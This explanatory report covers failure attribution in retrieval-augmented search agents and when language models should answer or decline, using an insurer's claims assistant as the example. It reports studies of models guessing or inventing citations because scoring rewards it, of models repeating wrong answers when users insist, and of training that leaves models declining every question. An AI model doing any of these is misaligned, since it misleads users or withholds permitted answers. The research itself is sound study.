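The coverage method checks how much of the correct final answer's wording appears in each step's documents, and identifies the earliest step below a threshold as the fault. In a three-step question, the final answer usually appears only in the last step's documents. A search for Satyo Husodo's birthplace would not normally return the name of East Timor's president, so step one fails the check even when nothing is wrong with it. The method named step one in 96 of the 100 failed runs, so its score of 0.91 shows only that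 it nearly always gives the same answer. Always naming step one would have scored higher.

The judge model reads the whole log. The repair test repeats one step's search on clean documents, keeps the other steps as they were and has the model answer again. It starts with the earliest step and selects the first one whose repair makes the answer right. Over all 100 runs, the repair test identified the right step 41 times, coverage 39 times and the judge 29 times. No method beat the simple baseline of always choosing step one, which would have been right 43 times, though that figure depends on how many failures started there. The judge also tends to select late steps. It selected step three in a third of the runs whose fault was at step one or two, which accounts for much of its better score at step three.

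All three methods also used the correct answer, which nobody has when a live assistant replies to a new question. Pothuru and colleagues therefore describe them as tools for benchmarks, not for deployment.

In a second set of runs, the researchers changed a single fact in otherwise relevant text, as they did with East Timor. When the fault was at step two, the judge was right in 49% of 51 failures and the repair test in 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. Coverage again scored 0%. A fourth method, which repairs a step and then lets the agent redo everything after it, scored only 14%, probably because it starts with step one. Redoing everything after step one repeats the search at step two, this time on clean documents, so the answer comes out right and the method wrongly identifies step one as the fault.

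The questions behind these results differ from step to step, because only runs that stayed wrong count. Pothuru and colleagues also ran no control in which the agent resumed without a planted fault, so some runs may have failed by chance rather than because of the fault.

### When a later search repairs the error

Most of the planted faults did not make the final answer wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of the MuSiQue runs in the main test, and in 96% to 98% of a matching set from HotpotQA. When the researchers altered a single fact at step one or two, the agents recovered in about 70% of cases. They recovered in only 27% when the fact was altered at step three, where few searches remained to correct it.

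The test makes recovery easy because the agent had already shown that it could answer each question, and because the researchers altered only the retrieved copy of a document, so a second search could find the original. By contrast, if an insurer's collection contained an outdated policy, repeated searches would keep returning it.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations by keeping the agent and its instructions the same and changing only what its searches returned. The scores are F1 on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5 7B, an older small model.

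| What the searches returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct text throughout | 44.8 |
| Misleading text early, correct text later | 39.1 |
| No evidence at all | 22.3 |
| Related but wrong text throughout | 9.5 |
| Text from the wrong pages throughout | 4.7 |

The agent largely recovered from an early error, but it did worse with persistently wrong results than with no results. GPT-4o also did worse with wrong evidence than with none, scoring 2.8 with text from the wrong pages and 52.7 without evidence. If the agent keeps getting bad documents, more searches give it more chances to be misled.

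Agents also seem to recover less often from errors that nobody planted. Liu and colleagues ran six agents on 830 hard questions and found that they usually retrieved useful evidence early or not at all. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but most of the extra searches found nothing new. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a document containing the answer, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. In tasks that involved operating websites instead of searching documents, an agent using GPT-5 resolved 66 of 201 errors without help (Duan, Jia and colleagues, *When to Intervene?*, 2026).

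Liu and colleagues also separated runs that never found the needed evidence from runs that found it and still failed. Missing evidence accounted for 52% to 64% of failures in five agents, and 48% in Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had almost the same accuracy, 68.6% and 69.2%, but DeepSeek's failures came mostly from missing evidence and Kimi's from misusing evidence it had found. Their developers could not learn from accuracy alone which problem to work on.

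### Locating errors in real runs

When errors occur naturally, someone has to decide which step was at fault before anyone can score a diagnosis. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, had experts mark the critical step in 1,243 failed search runs, which averaged 73 messages. The critical step is the earliest one where a correction would have made it possible to reach the right answer. It fell in the last third of the run in 45.9% of cases, so a developer who always starts with the first search would often look in the wrong place.

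Their method, also called SearchAuditor, has a model examine each run in three ways. The model reads the run freely, traces each unmet condition in the question back to its source, and goes through the decisions in order. Another call to the model then checks the three reports against the log. With GPT-5.5, the method identified the exact step at fault in 44.9% of runs, compared with 39.0% for the best existing method. It was told that the run had failed but, unlike the methods in AgenticRAG-FP, was not given the right answer. The test included only runs in which the experts could identify the error from the log, so results on an unselected batch would probably be worse.

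Judges often stop at the first plausible explanation. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, prompted judges to challenge their diagnosis and read parts of the log they had skipped. On 33 runs by research agents, this raised GPT-5.5's success at finding the earliest harmful passage from 18% to 24%, a gain of only two runs.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score on general agent logs of 52% for short logs and 39% for long ones, with GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 among the models tested. An insurer can use such a model to suggest where to start reading a log, but a person still has to check the step it identifies.

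### Repairing from the earliest failure

A developer who knows where a run went wrong can keep the good steps and redo only the rest. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) does this with a small model trained to diagnose failed runs.

The model first checks whether the answer is right but in the wrong form, such as "27 years old" where the key has "27". If the answer is wrong, the model judges whether the retrieved text was sufficient. If the text was sufficient, the model looks for the first reasoning error. Otherwise, it checks where the names and facts in each query came from. A specific query built from the question or earlier documents is valid, and if it returned nothing useful, the retriever is at fault. If the queries rely on something the agent made up, the fault is in the reasoning behind them. In the Idaho case, a query about Uttarakhand would probably fail this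 check, because the question didn't mention the place.

Depending on the diagnosis, Doctor-RAG rewords the answer, reasons again over the same documents, rewrites the failed queries and retrieves more, or plans new searches from the point of failure. With Qwen3 8B as the agent's model, it corrected 21.8% of failed runs. Starting again from scratch corrected 12.2% and took more than twice as long.

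Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. To repair the form of an answer, Doctor-RAG generates at least ten versions, and the repair counts as successful if any of them matches the answer key. The published rates imply that about a quarter of its repairs were of this kind. Such repairs would be of little use to a claims officer, who already had the right answer. Doctor-RAG's diagnosis model also receives the correct answer, so it suits failed test questions better than live ones. Its diagnoses agreed with a larger model's 81.3% of the time, but Jiao and colleagues report no comparison with human labels.

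An exact diagnosis may matter less for repair than these scores suggest. When Jiao and colleagues replaced 587 mistaken diagnoses with the larger model's labels, the share of successful repairs rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of the mistakes were confusions between a failed search and a badly chosen query, and Doctor-RAG responds to both by searching again with new queries. Without being given the right answer, SearchAuditor repaired 17.4% of Kimi K2.6's failed runs on one set of questions.

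### Retrieving, delivering and answering

An agent can also fail to correct itself when the evidence is available. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly asked models questions without giving them documents, kept the wrong answers, and replayed each one as an earlier turn in a conversation. They then intervened at different points in the search to see what would lead the agent to the right answer. The table combines runs with and without the replayed answer.

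| Stage | Measure | Qwen3.5 35B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Runs whose search results included the page with the answer, without help | 44% | 31–42% |
| Delivery | Runs that opened a decisive source after the researchers listed the page first | 36–40% | 38–46% |
| Completion | Correct answers after the researchers put the decisive passage in the context | 44 of 50 | 21 of 51 |

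The right page was placed first in the search results, but each agent saw only a title and a short preview and usually didn't open a decisive source. Someone checking only the logged search results would count those failures as successful retrieval, even though the model never received the text it needed.

Putting the decisive passage into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a passage that didn't contain the answer. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and then returned nothing. A better retriever would not have helped in those 19 runs, and the developer would need to change how the agent decides to stop. When Nemotron gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. The test used only about 25 questions per model, with reasoning switched off, so the size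 of these effects may differ in other systems.

Returning 20 results per search instead of five didn't help much either. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, it raised recall of the needed documents by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

### How an earlier turn changes the reply

Pagadala and colleagues also tested four models without search. They used the same passages each time and changed only how the conversation presented the earlier wrong answer. In one version, the assistant had stated it confidently. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the assistant to confirm it. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, abstention changed by these amounts compared with a conversation with no earlier answer.

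| Model | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 points | +21.1 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |

The drop in how often Gemma declined to answer was harmful. Of 383 questions it declined when the conversation held no earlier answer, it repeated the wrong answer to 160 after seeing that answer stated confidently. Nemotron hardly changed because it almost never declined, even without an earlier answer.

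The increases for gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 are harder to interpret. A model counts as abstaining if it says it can't confirm the user's claim, so the request for confirmation may have caused the increases more than the user's insistence did. The two versions also differ in who states the answer, and the study can't separate these effects.

Earlier turns can lower accuracy even when the passages contain the answer. When an earlier turn gave a confident answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, while the other three models lost at most two points. When the user insisted, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6, with gpt-oss more often declining to answer than agreeing with the user.

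These effects can mislead a developer who reruns a failed question. If the officer had argued with the assistant before getting the wrong answer, asking the question in a new conversation may produce a correct reply even though the search and the model haven't changed. The developer should run the question in both the original conversation and a new one, with the same passages in the context. If only the original conversation produces the error, the earlier turns are the likely cause, and a better retriever won't fix it.

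## When declining costs less than answering

No matter how well a team repairs its search, some questions will reach the language model without the evidence needed to answer them. Whether the model should then answer or say "I don't know" depends on how likely its answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and what the person would do without an answer.

### The confidence threshold

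Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores 0. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p × 1 − k × (1 − p)

The expected score for answering is at least 0, the score for declining, exactly when p ≥ k/(k + 1). If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (k = 1), the assistant should answer when it is at least 50% sure. The threshold rises to 80% at k = 4 and 90% at k = 9. At k = 0 the threshold is zero, so the assistant should always answer.

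C. K. Chow analysed this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems with a "reject option", which lets them refuse to classify a case. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener systematically described what such systems gain and lose by refusing, under the name selective classification. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) reviews this history and defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers because its confidence reaches the threshold, and selective accuracy as the share of those answers that are right.

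Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, 80% on 25 and 40% on 15. The last three columns show its expected total score at different penalties.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83% | 83 | 32 | −70 |
| Those with at least an 80% chance | 85% | 91% | 77 | 53 | 5 |
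| Those with a 95% chance | 60% | 95% | 57 | 48 | 30 |

Declining more questions raises selective accuracy but lowers coverage, and each of the three policies is best at one of the penalties. The option to decline helps more when errors carry a larger penalty. For a standard model of learning from examples, *Answer or Abstain* (2026) proves that this option can reduce the worst-case shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 2 at a threshold of 75%, and at most 5 at 90%.

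### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set k to zero, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that declining is never the best response when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, while declining always scores 0.

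"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing invented facts could get a 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues then argue that these scores shape the models, because developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and which model to release. A model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that expresses uncertainty. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, since a model whose search has failed can still raise its score by guessing.

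*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but subtracting a tenth of a point per error is enough to reverse the order. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer.

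Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). Giving a fraction t of full credit for declining and none for an error creates the same incentive. They want existing tests to adopt open rubrics because they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the scores developers already compete on.

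In a demonstration of how scoring affects which methods look good, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. The figures below are average scores without and with this check, when the question didn't include the scoring rule.

| Model | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
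| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced declining with a choice between the two answers, so that gain shows only that a second attempt helps. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

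### Objections to the incentive argument

The best evidence that rewards affect guessing comes from experiments that change them during training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for an error. On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while declining rose from almost nothing to 34%. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 declined every question. Training rewards can therefore make a model guess or decline. But the experiments didn't test how much public leaderboards influence the rewards that companies choose, so they leave open whether models guess because guessing raises test scores.

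Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect of such incentives in models that developers had already released. Naboulsi registered predictions in advance and put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Later training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in models with this training than in models without it. That fits the incentive account. But Naboulsi had also predicted that later training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, and this pattern didn't appear. The models may instead have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward for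 citations during training.

The incentive also comes from human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that models trained on their ratings learn to produce them. Changing how public tests are scored would not fix that. However, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer lowers its accuracy score, so developers can't be aiming only for accuracy.

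It is also unclear whether models respond to a penalty stated in the question. In the SimpleQA experiment, they declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But when Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of their answers wrong. The questions may explain part of the difference, since those in SimpleQA cover obscure facts and those in the other test were mathematics, medicine and science problems. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another experiment in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

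Supporters of open rubrics can fairly reply that training never rewarded models for learning the rule. But when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying stated penalties, it responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A good assistant therefore has to judge the stakes itself. An invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift, but both count the same when answers are scored only as right, wrong or declined. An insurer can set penalties for its own questions without waiting for public tests to change.

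### What the person does next

A score of 0 for declining treats "I don't know" as the end of the matter. The claims officer still has to decide whether the policy covers the geyser, and her decision may be wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, build this into the calculation. In their setup, a model either makes a prediction or says PASS, and a person then decides, perhaps with information the model lacks. The older approach, learning to reject, minimises

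Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × γ]

where s is 1 if the model passes on a case and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a fixed charge for passing. Learning to defer replaces the fixed charge with the loss from the person's own decision on that case:

Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

The two are equivalent if the person's loss is the same for every case, which is rarely true. Madras and colleagues describe a model that detects melanoma poorly when the tumour has no pigment. Its uncertainty is a reason to pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction. They add that a model should pass cases to the doctor less often when they come from a group the doctor treats unfairly.

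For the geyser claim, suppose the insurer loses 10 units when the officer acts on a wrong answer and nothing when the answer is right. Without an answer from the model, she gets 20% of such decisions wrong, and the delay adds a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 = 2.5 if the model declines and 10 × (1 − p) if it answers, where p is the probability that its answer is right. Answering has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.75.

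If C is the cost of an error, e the officer's error rate without an answer and d the cost of delay, the threshold is:

p ≥ 1 − e − d/C

Suppose being told "I don't know" raises her error rate to 30%, perhaps because she takes it to mean the policy contains no exclusion. Declining then costs 3.5, and the threshold falls to 0.65. An assistant that is 70% sure should decline in the first case and answer in this one. If the message instead led her to the right page and cut her error rate to 10%, the threshold would rise to 0.85. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually react, because Madras and colleagues treated the person's behaviour as fixed and used simulated decision-makers in their tests.

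Increasing the loss from an error raises the threshold less here than under the simple scoring rule. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises only from 0.75 to 0.795, because the officer's own mistakes also lead to the larger loss. The threshold can never exceed 0.8, her accuracy when working alone. The simple rule has no such limit, because it assumes that declining always avoids the loss.

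Sometimes the assistant should answer the questions it is less sure of and decline those it is more sure of. Suppose it is right 60% of the time about old thatched houses, where the officer is right 50% of the time, and 85% of the time about geysers, where an experienced officer is right 95% of the time. With the same costs as before, the assistant needs to be right at least 45% of the time to answer about thatch and 90% to answer about geysers. It should therefore answer questions about thatch and leave questions about geysers to the officer.

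### How costly an error must be

The table applies these penalties to a comparison of the commercial products that Do Rosario and colleagues tested in August 2026. The scores depend only on whether answers were true and leave out the study's penalty for true answers to canary questions. The last three columns give the average score per question. The counts are calculated from the published rates and may be off by one or two.

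| Product | Right | Wrong | Declined | k = 1 | k = 9 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,844 | 57 | 99 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Gemini | 2,904 | 90 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2,596 | 67 | 334 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

CustomGPT.ai's product, the most cautious, has one question fewer in each of the three runs' combined total of 3,000 for every technical failure, three in all. It draws level with the Gemini product, which almost never declines, when

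(2,904 − 90k) / 3,000 = (2,596 − 67k) / 2,997

which gives k ≈ 13.3. A wrong answer must cost about 13 times what a right one is worth before the cautious product comes out ahead. Put differently, it gave up 308 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only for a user whose confidence threshold is above 93%.

The figure of 13 is rough because it is based on those 23 wrong answers, which come from three runs over the same questions. The break-even penalty would be about 7 if the true difference were twice as large, and about 27 if it were half as large. When the two products answered, their accuracy was too close for the test to separate them.

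OpenAI's product gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than CustomGPT.ai's, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for an error. It also scores higher than Gemini's once that penalty exceeds about 1.8 times the value of a right answer. Declining questions improves an assistant's score only if it would have answered them wrongly.

A model can seldom answer canary questions about private documents correctly from its training. Counting all canary answers as wrong, as Do Rosario and colleagues did, lowers the break-even penalty to about 5.6.

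Canaries made up only 1.8% of the questions. If 10% of an insurer's questions had no answer in its collection and both products behaved as they did in the test, the break-even penalty would be about 1. An insurer therefore needs to know how often its staff ask questions its documents can't answer before it decides how cautious a product it needs.

The geyser example fits the same scale. A right answer is 2.5 better than declining and a wrong one is 7.5 worse, so k = 7.5/2.5 = 3. At that penalty, OpenAI's product ranks first and CustomGPT.ai's ranks last on the public questions. If 10% of the questions were unanswerable, CustomGPT.ai's would rank above Gemini's.

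### Confidence, costs and unchecked answers

All these thresholds assume calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the scoring rule gives a model an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that its confidence is calibrated. Suppose the assistant reports 85% confidence on geyser claims but is right only 70% of the time. It would answer, with an average penalty of 3.0, when the penalty for declining would have been 2.5.

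Retrieval failures can produce this kind of false confidence, for instance when the cover clause reaches the model without its exclusion. A higher threshold may not help. Doku proves that raising it can lower selective accuracy if any band of answers is more accurate, on average, than the answers with higher confidence. In a test that predicted later film ratings from earlier ones, this pattern appeared as often when confidence was based on the amount of data as when the system declined at random. The system had plenty of data about tastes that had since changed. An outdated policy could mislead an insurer's assistant in a similar way, though Doku didn't test question answering.

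A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is imperfect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalties for wrong answers rose, even when declining would have scored better. The researchers then used each model's stated confidence and the known penalty to decide for it when to decline, which could improve scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions.

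The costs are also harder to estimate than the example suggests. If the assistant wrongly tells the officer that the policy covers the damage, the insurer pays a claim it doesn't owe. If it wrongly tells her that the policy doesn't, a family pays for a ceiling repair the insurer should have covered. The insurer and the family would assign different costs to these errors, and a single value of C can't reflect both. The officer's error rate is also uncertain. The insurer should measure it on the questions the assistant would decline, which are probably harder than average.

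Finally, the example assumes that the officer acts on every answer. Suppose instead that she catches 40% of the wrong ones and then decides alone, at the usual cost of 2.5. A wrong answer now costs 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 7 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.64. If she also rejects one right answer in ten, the threshold is 0.67.

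## How models are brought to say "I don't know", and how well they do it

An insurer that has chosen a confidence threshold still needs a way to make its assistant decline to answer. It can put an instruction in the prompt, add a separate check that blocks doubtful answers, or use a model that was rewarded for declining during training. Most teams start with the prompt because it is very easy to change.

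### Instructions and an "unknown" option

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lack the answer. The 12 models had 135 million to 32 billion parameters, and each got 300 questions with sufficient context and 300 without. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient context. They also declined up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient context.

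A similar instruction worked much better in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), but only when the context lacked the answer. In that case, three small models answered at most 3% of questions. When the context included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the same questions. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference. A clause that covers escaping water is such a passage if it is retrieved without its exclusion, so an insurer shouldn't expect the instruction to prevent a wrong answer.

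A passage can also prompt a wrong answer even when it supports no answer. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that gave only the broader category of an answer with pages that gave no information about it. Qwen2.5 7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time when the page gave no information and 55.3% when it gave the category. For OLMo 2, the rates were 45.0% and 18.1%. When three models of this size answered from the category alone, they were right only about half the time. The two groups used different questions, and those with a category were harder even without a page. Allowing for that, a page with no information raised the rate of declining by 28.5 percentage points over having no page, and a page with the category raised it by 14.7.

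An explicit option to decline works well for at least one recent large model. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude agents 18 scientific tasks and added an answer option saying that the data were insufficient. Opus 5.5 never chose this option when the data were intact, though 18 tasks is a small sample, and chose it 59% of the time after the researchers withdrew the evidence. Adding the option reduced the share of runs with withdrawn evidence in which the model gave the original answer from 85% to 37%. Some of the remaining answers came from ruling out the alternatives, which the agents could do without the data.

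Prompt wording can also help. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that a system prompt describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more unanswerable questions, without declining many more answerable ones. Stating a numerical penalty for errors has had much less effect on most models. Models seem to follow a description more easily than a penalty, which they can use only if they can also estimate their chance of being right.

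### A gate outside the model

A gate is separate software that decides whether the user sees the model's answer or "I don't know". Joren and colleagues built one from two signals. The first is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, they collected 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. The second signal is a yes-or-no label from their smaller sufficiency rater.

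They didn't let the rater decide alone, because models often answer correctly from insufficient context. Instead, they combined the signals with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Let q be the model's confidence, and let s be 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The estimated risk of a wrong answer is then:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a − bq − cs

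The software learns the weights a, b and c from questions with known answers. Suppose it learns a = 2, b = 4 and c = 1.5 (invented numbers), and the insurer accepts a risk of up to 15%. An answer given with 80% confidence has a risk of 6% if the context is sufficient and 23% if it isn't, so the claims officer sees it only if the context is sufficient. The officer also sees an answer with 60% confidence and sufficient context, which has a risk of 13%. The insurer can make the assistant more cautious by lowering the limit, without changing the model.

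The combined gate improved selective accuracy by 2–10% over confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Gemma 27B gained the most, on HotpotQA at settings that let through only the safest answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, the software gave the sufficiency label no weight for Gemma, so the gate relied on confidence alone. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues think its confidence score already captured most of the predictable errors.

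*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* supports having a gate check the passages and not just the answer. One of its test sets uses invented news, so a model can't answer from memory, much as with an insurer's private policies. On that set, four methods that read a generated answer ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Checking the passages first also saves the time of generating answers that would be withheld.

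The gate can still let a wrong answer through when both signals are wrong at once, which may happen when retrieval returns the cover clause without its exclusion.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples

A gate needs a second model on every question, which adds a lot of computation if the model that answers is small. Joren and colleagues therefore tried to teach two small models to decline by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a set of examples. They made three training sets from 2,000 questions with retrieved text. The first kept all the correct answers. The second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know", and the third did the same for 400 questions whose retrieved text was insufficient. The cells below give the percentages of MuSiQue questions that the models answered correctly, declined to answer and answered wrongly.

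| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 |
| Correct answers only | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 |
| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 |
| "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient context | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 |

After every kind of fine-tuning, both models declined questions less often and gave more wrong answers than before. The same happened on HotpotQA. Adding "I don't know" examples restored only some of the caution that the other examples had removed.

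The training sets may explain why. More than half of the MuSiQue contexts that Joren and colleagues examined were insufficient to answer the question. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient context, but the third set used "I don't know" as the answer for only 400 of them. The other 700 or so would have trained the model to give answers that the text didn't support. The experiment is good evidence against this training method, but it doesn't rule out one that uses "I don't know" as the answer to every question with insufficient context.

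Other kinds of training have made models decline to answer more often. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example replies, and then on people's preferences between replies, generally improved its ability to decline unanswerable questions. But the first stage sharply reduced its ability to decline questions whose context lacked a needed detail, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. These questions are the kind closest to a retrieval failure.

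*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also compared an open model, OLMo 2, before and after training on preferences. This training improved the model's recognition of flawed evidence at every size, and more than tripled it at 7 billion parameters. But recognition started very low, and even the largest version handled only 19.3% of the flawed cases correctly.

### Penalising wrong answers during training

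Reinforcement learning can teach a model to say "I don't know" without examples of that response. The model tries many answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforced hesitation, the November 2025 method mentioned earlier, Mohamadi and colleagues subtract λ points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". These results are for a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and some are calculated from the published figures.

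| Penalty λ in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. The strong penalty (λ = 10) removed another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 25 more right ones, so it is better than the mild penalty only if a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right one does good.

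At one point early in training, the λ = 10 model declined 97% of the easier logic puzzles. It later declined only about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. This suggests that the model had learned something about which puzzles it could solve, because a model that had only become more cautious would have kept declining the easier ones too.

Training that rewards declining can leave a model permanently declining every question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. With standard methods and c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up declining every mathematics problem in its training set. In a simple maze task, any c of 0.3 or more led to the same result.

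The cause lies in how these methods learn. They strengthen successful attempts in proportion to how often they occur, so a model that almost always declines gets almost no push back towards solving problems. Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with:

J = (1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and otherwise declines, with c = 0.4. If its success rate doubles to 0.2%, the average reward rises by only 0.0006, almost too little to affect training, but J rises by 0.6 × log 2 ≈ 0.42. The logarithm makes rare successes count for more, so training still strongly encourages the model to try. Trained with this objective, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21% of its training problems and declined to answer 58%.

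They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow an instruction at the end of each question. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to taking care and not guessing. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of these problems to begin with, so most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. On easier questions, the same caution could withhold more correct answers.

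Mohamadi and colleagues found that a single model trained on varying penalties responded only weakly to the penalty in the prompt. But Arora and colleagues, who used verbal instructions and a different objective, got a large response from a single model. A developer could therefore offer one model with several levels of caution, and an insurer could set the level for each kind of question.

The caution also carried over to some extent from mathematics to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score rose from 0.472 with a mild instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, while a similar model with ordinary training scored 0.590. F1 here combines how many unanswerable questions a model declines with how often it is right to decline. Neither team tested retrieval. An insurer or its supplier could create suitable training questions by removing the decisive clause from some contexts,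 but these experiments don't show that a model would then notice a missing exclusion.

### Partial answers, questions and referrals

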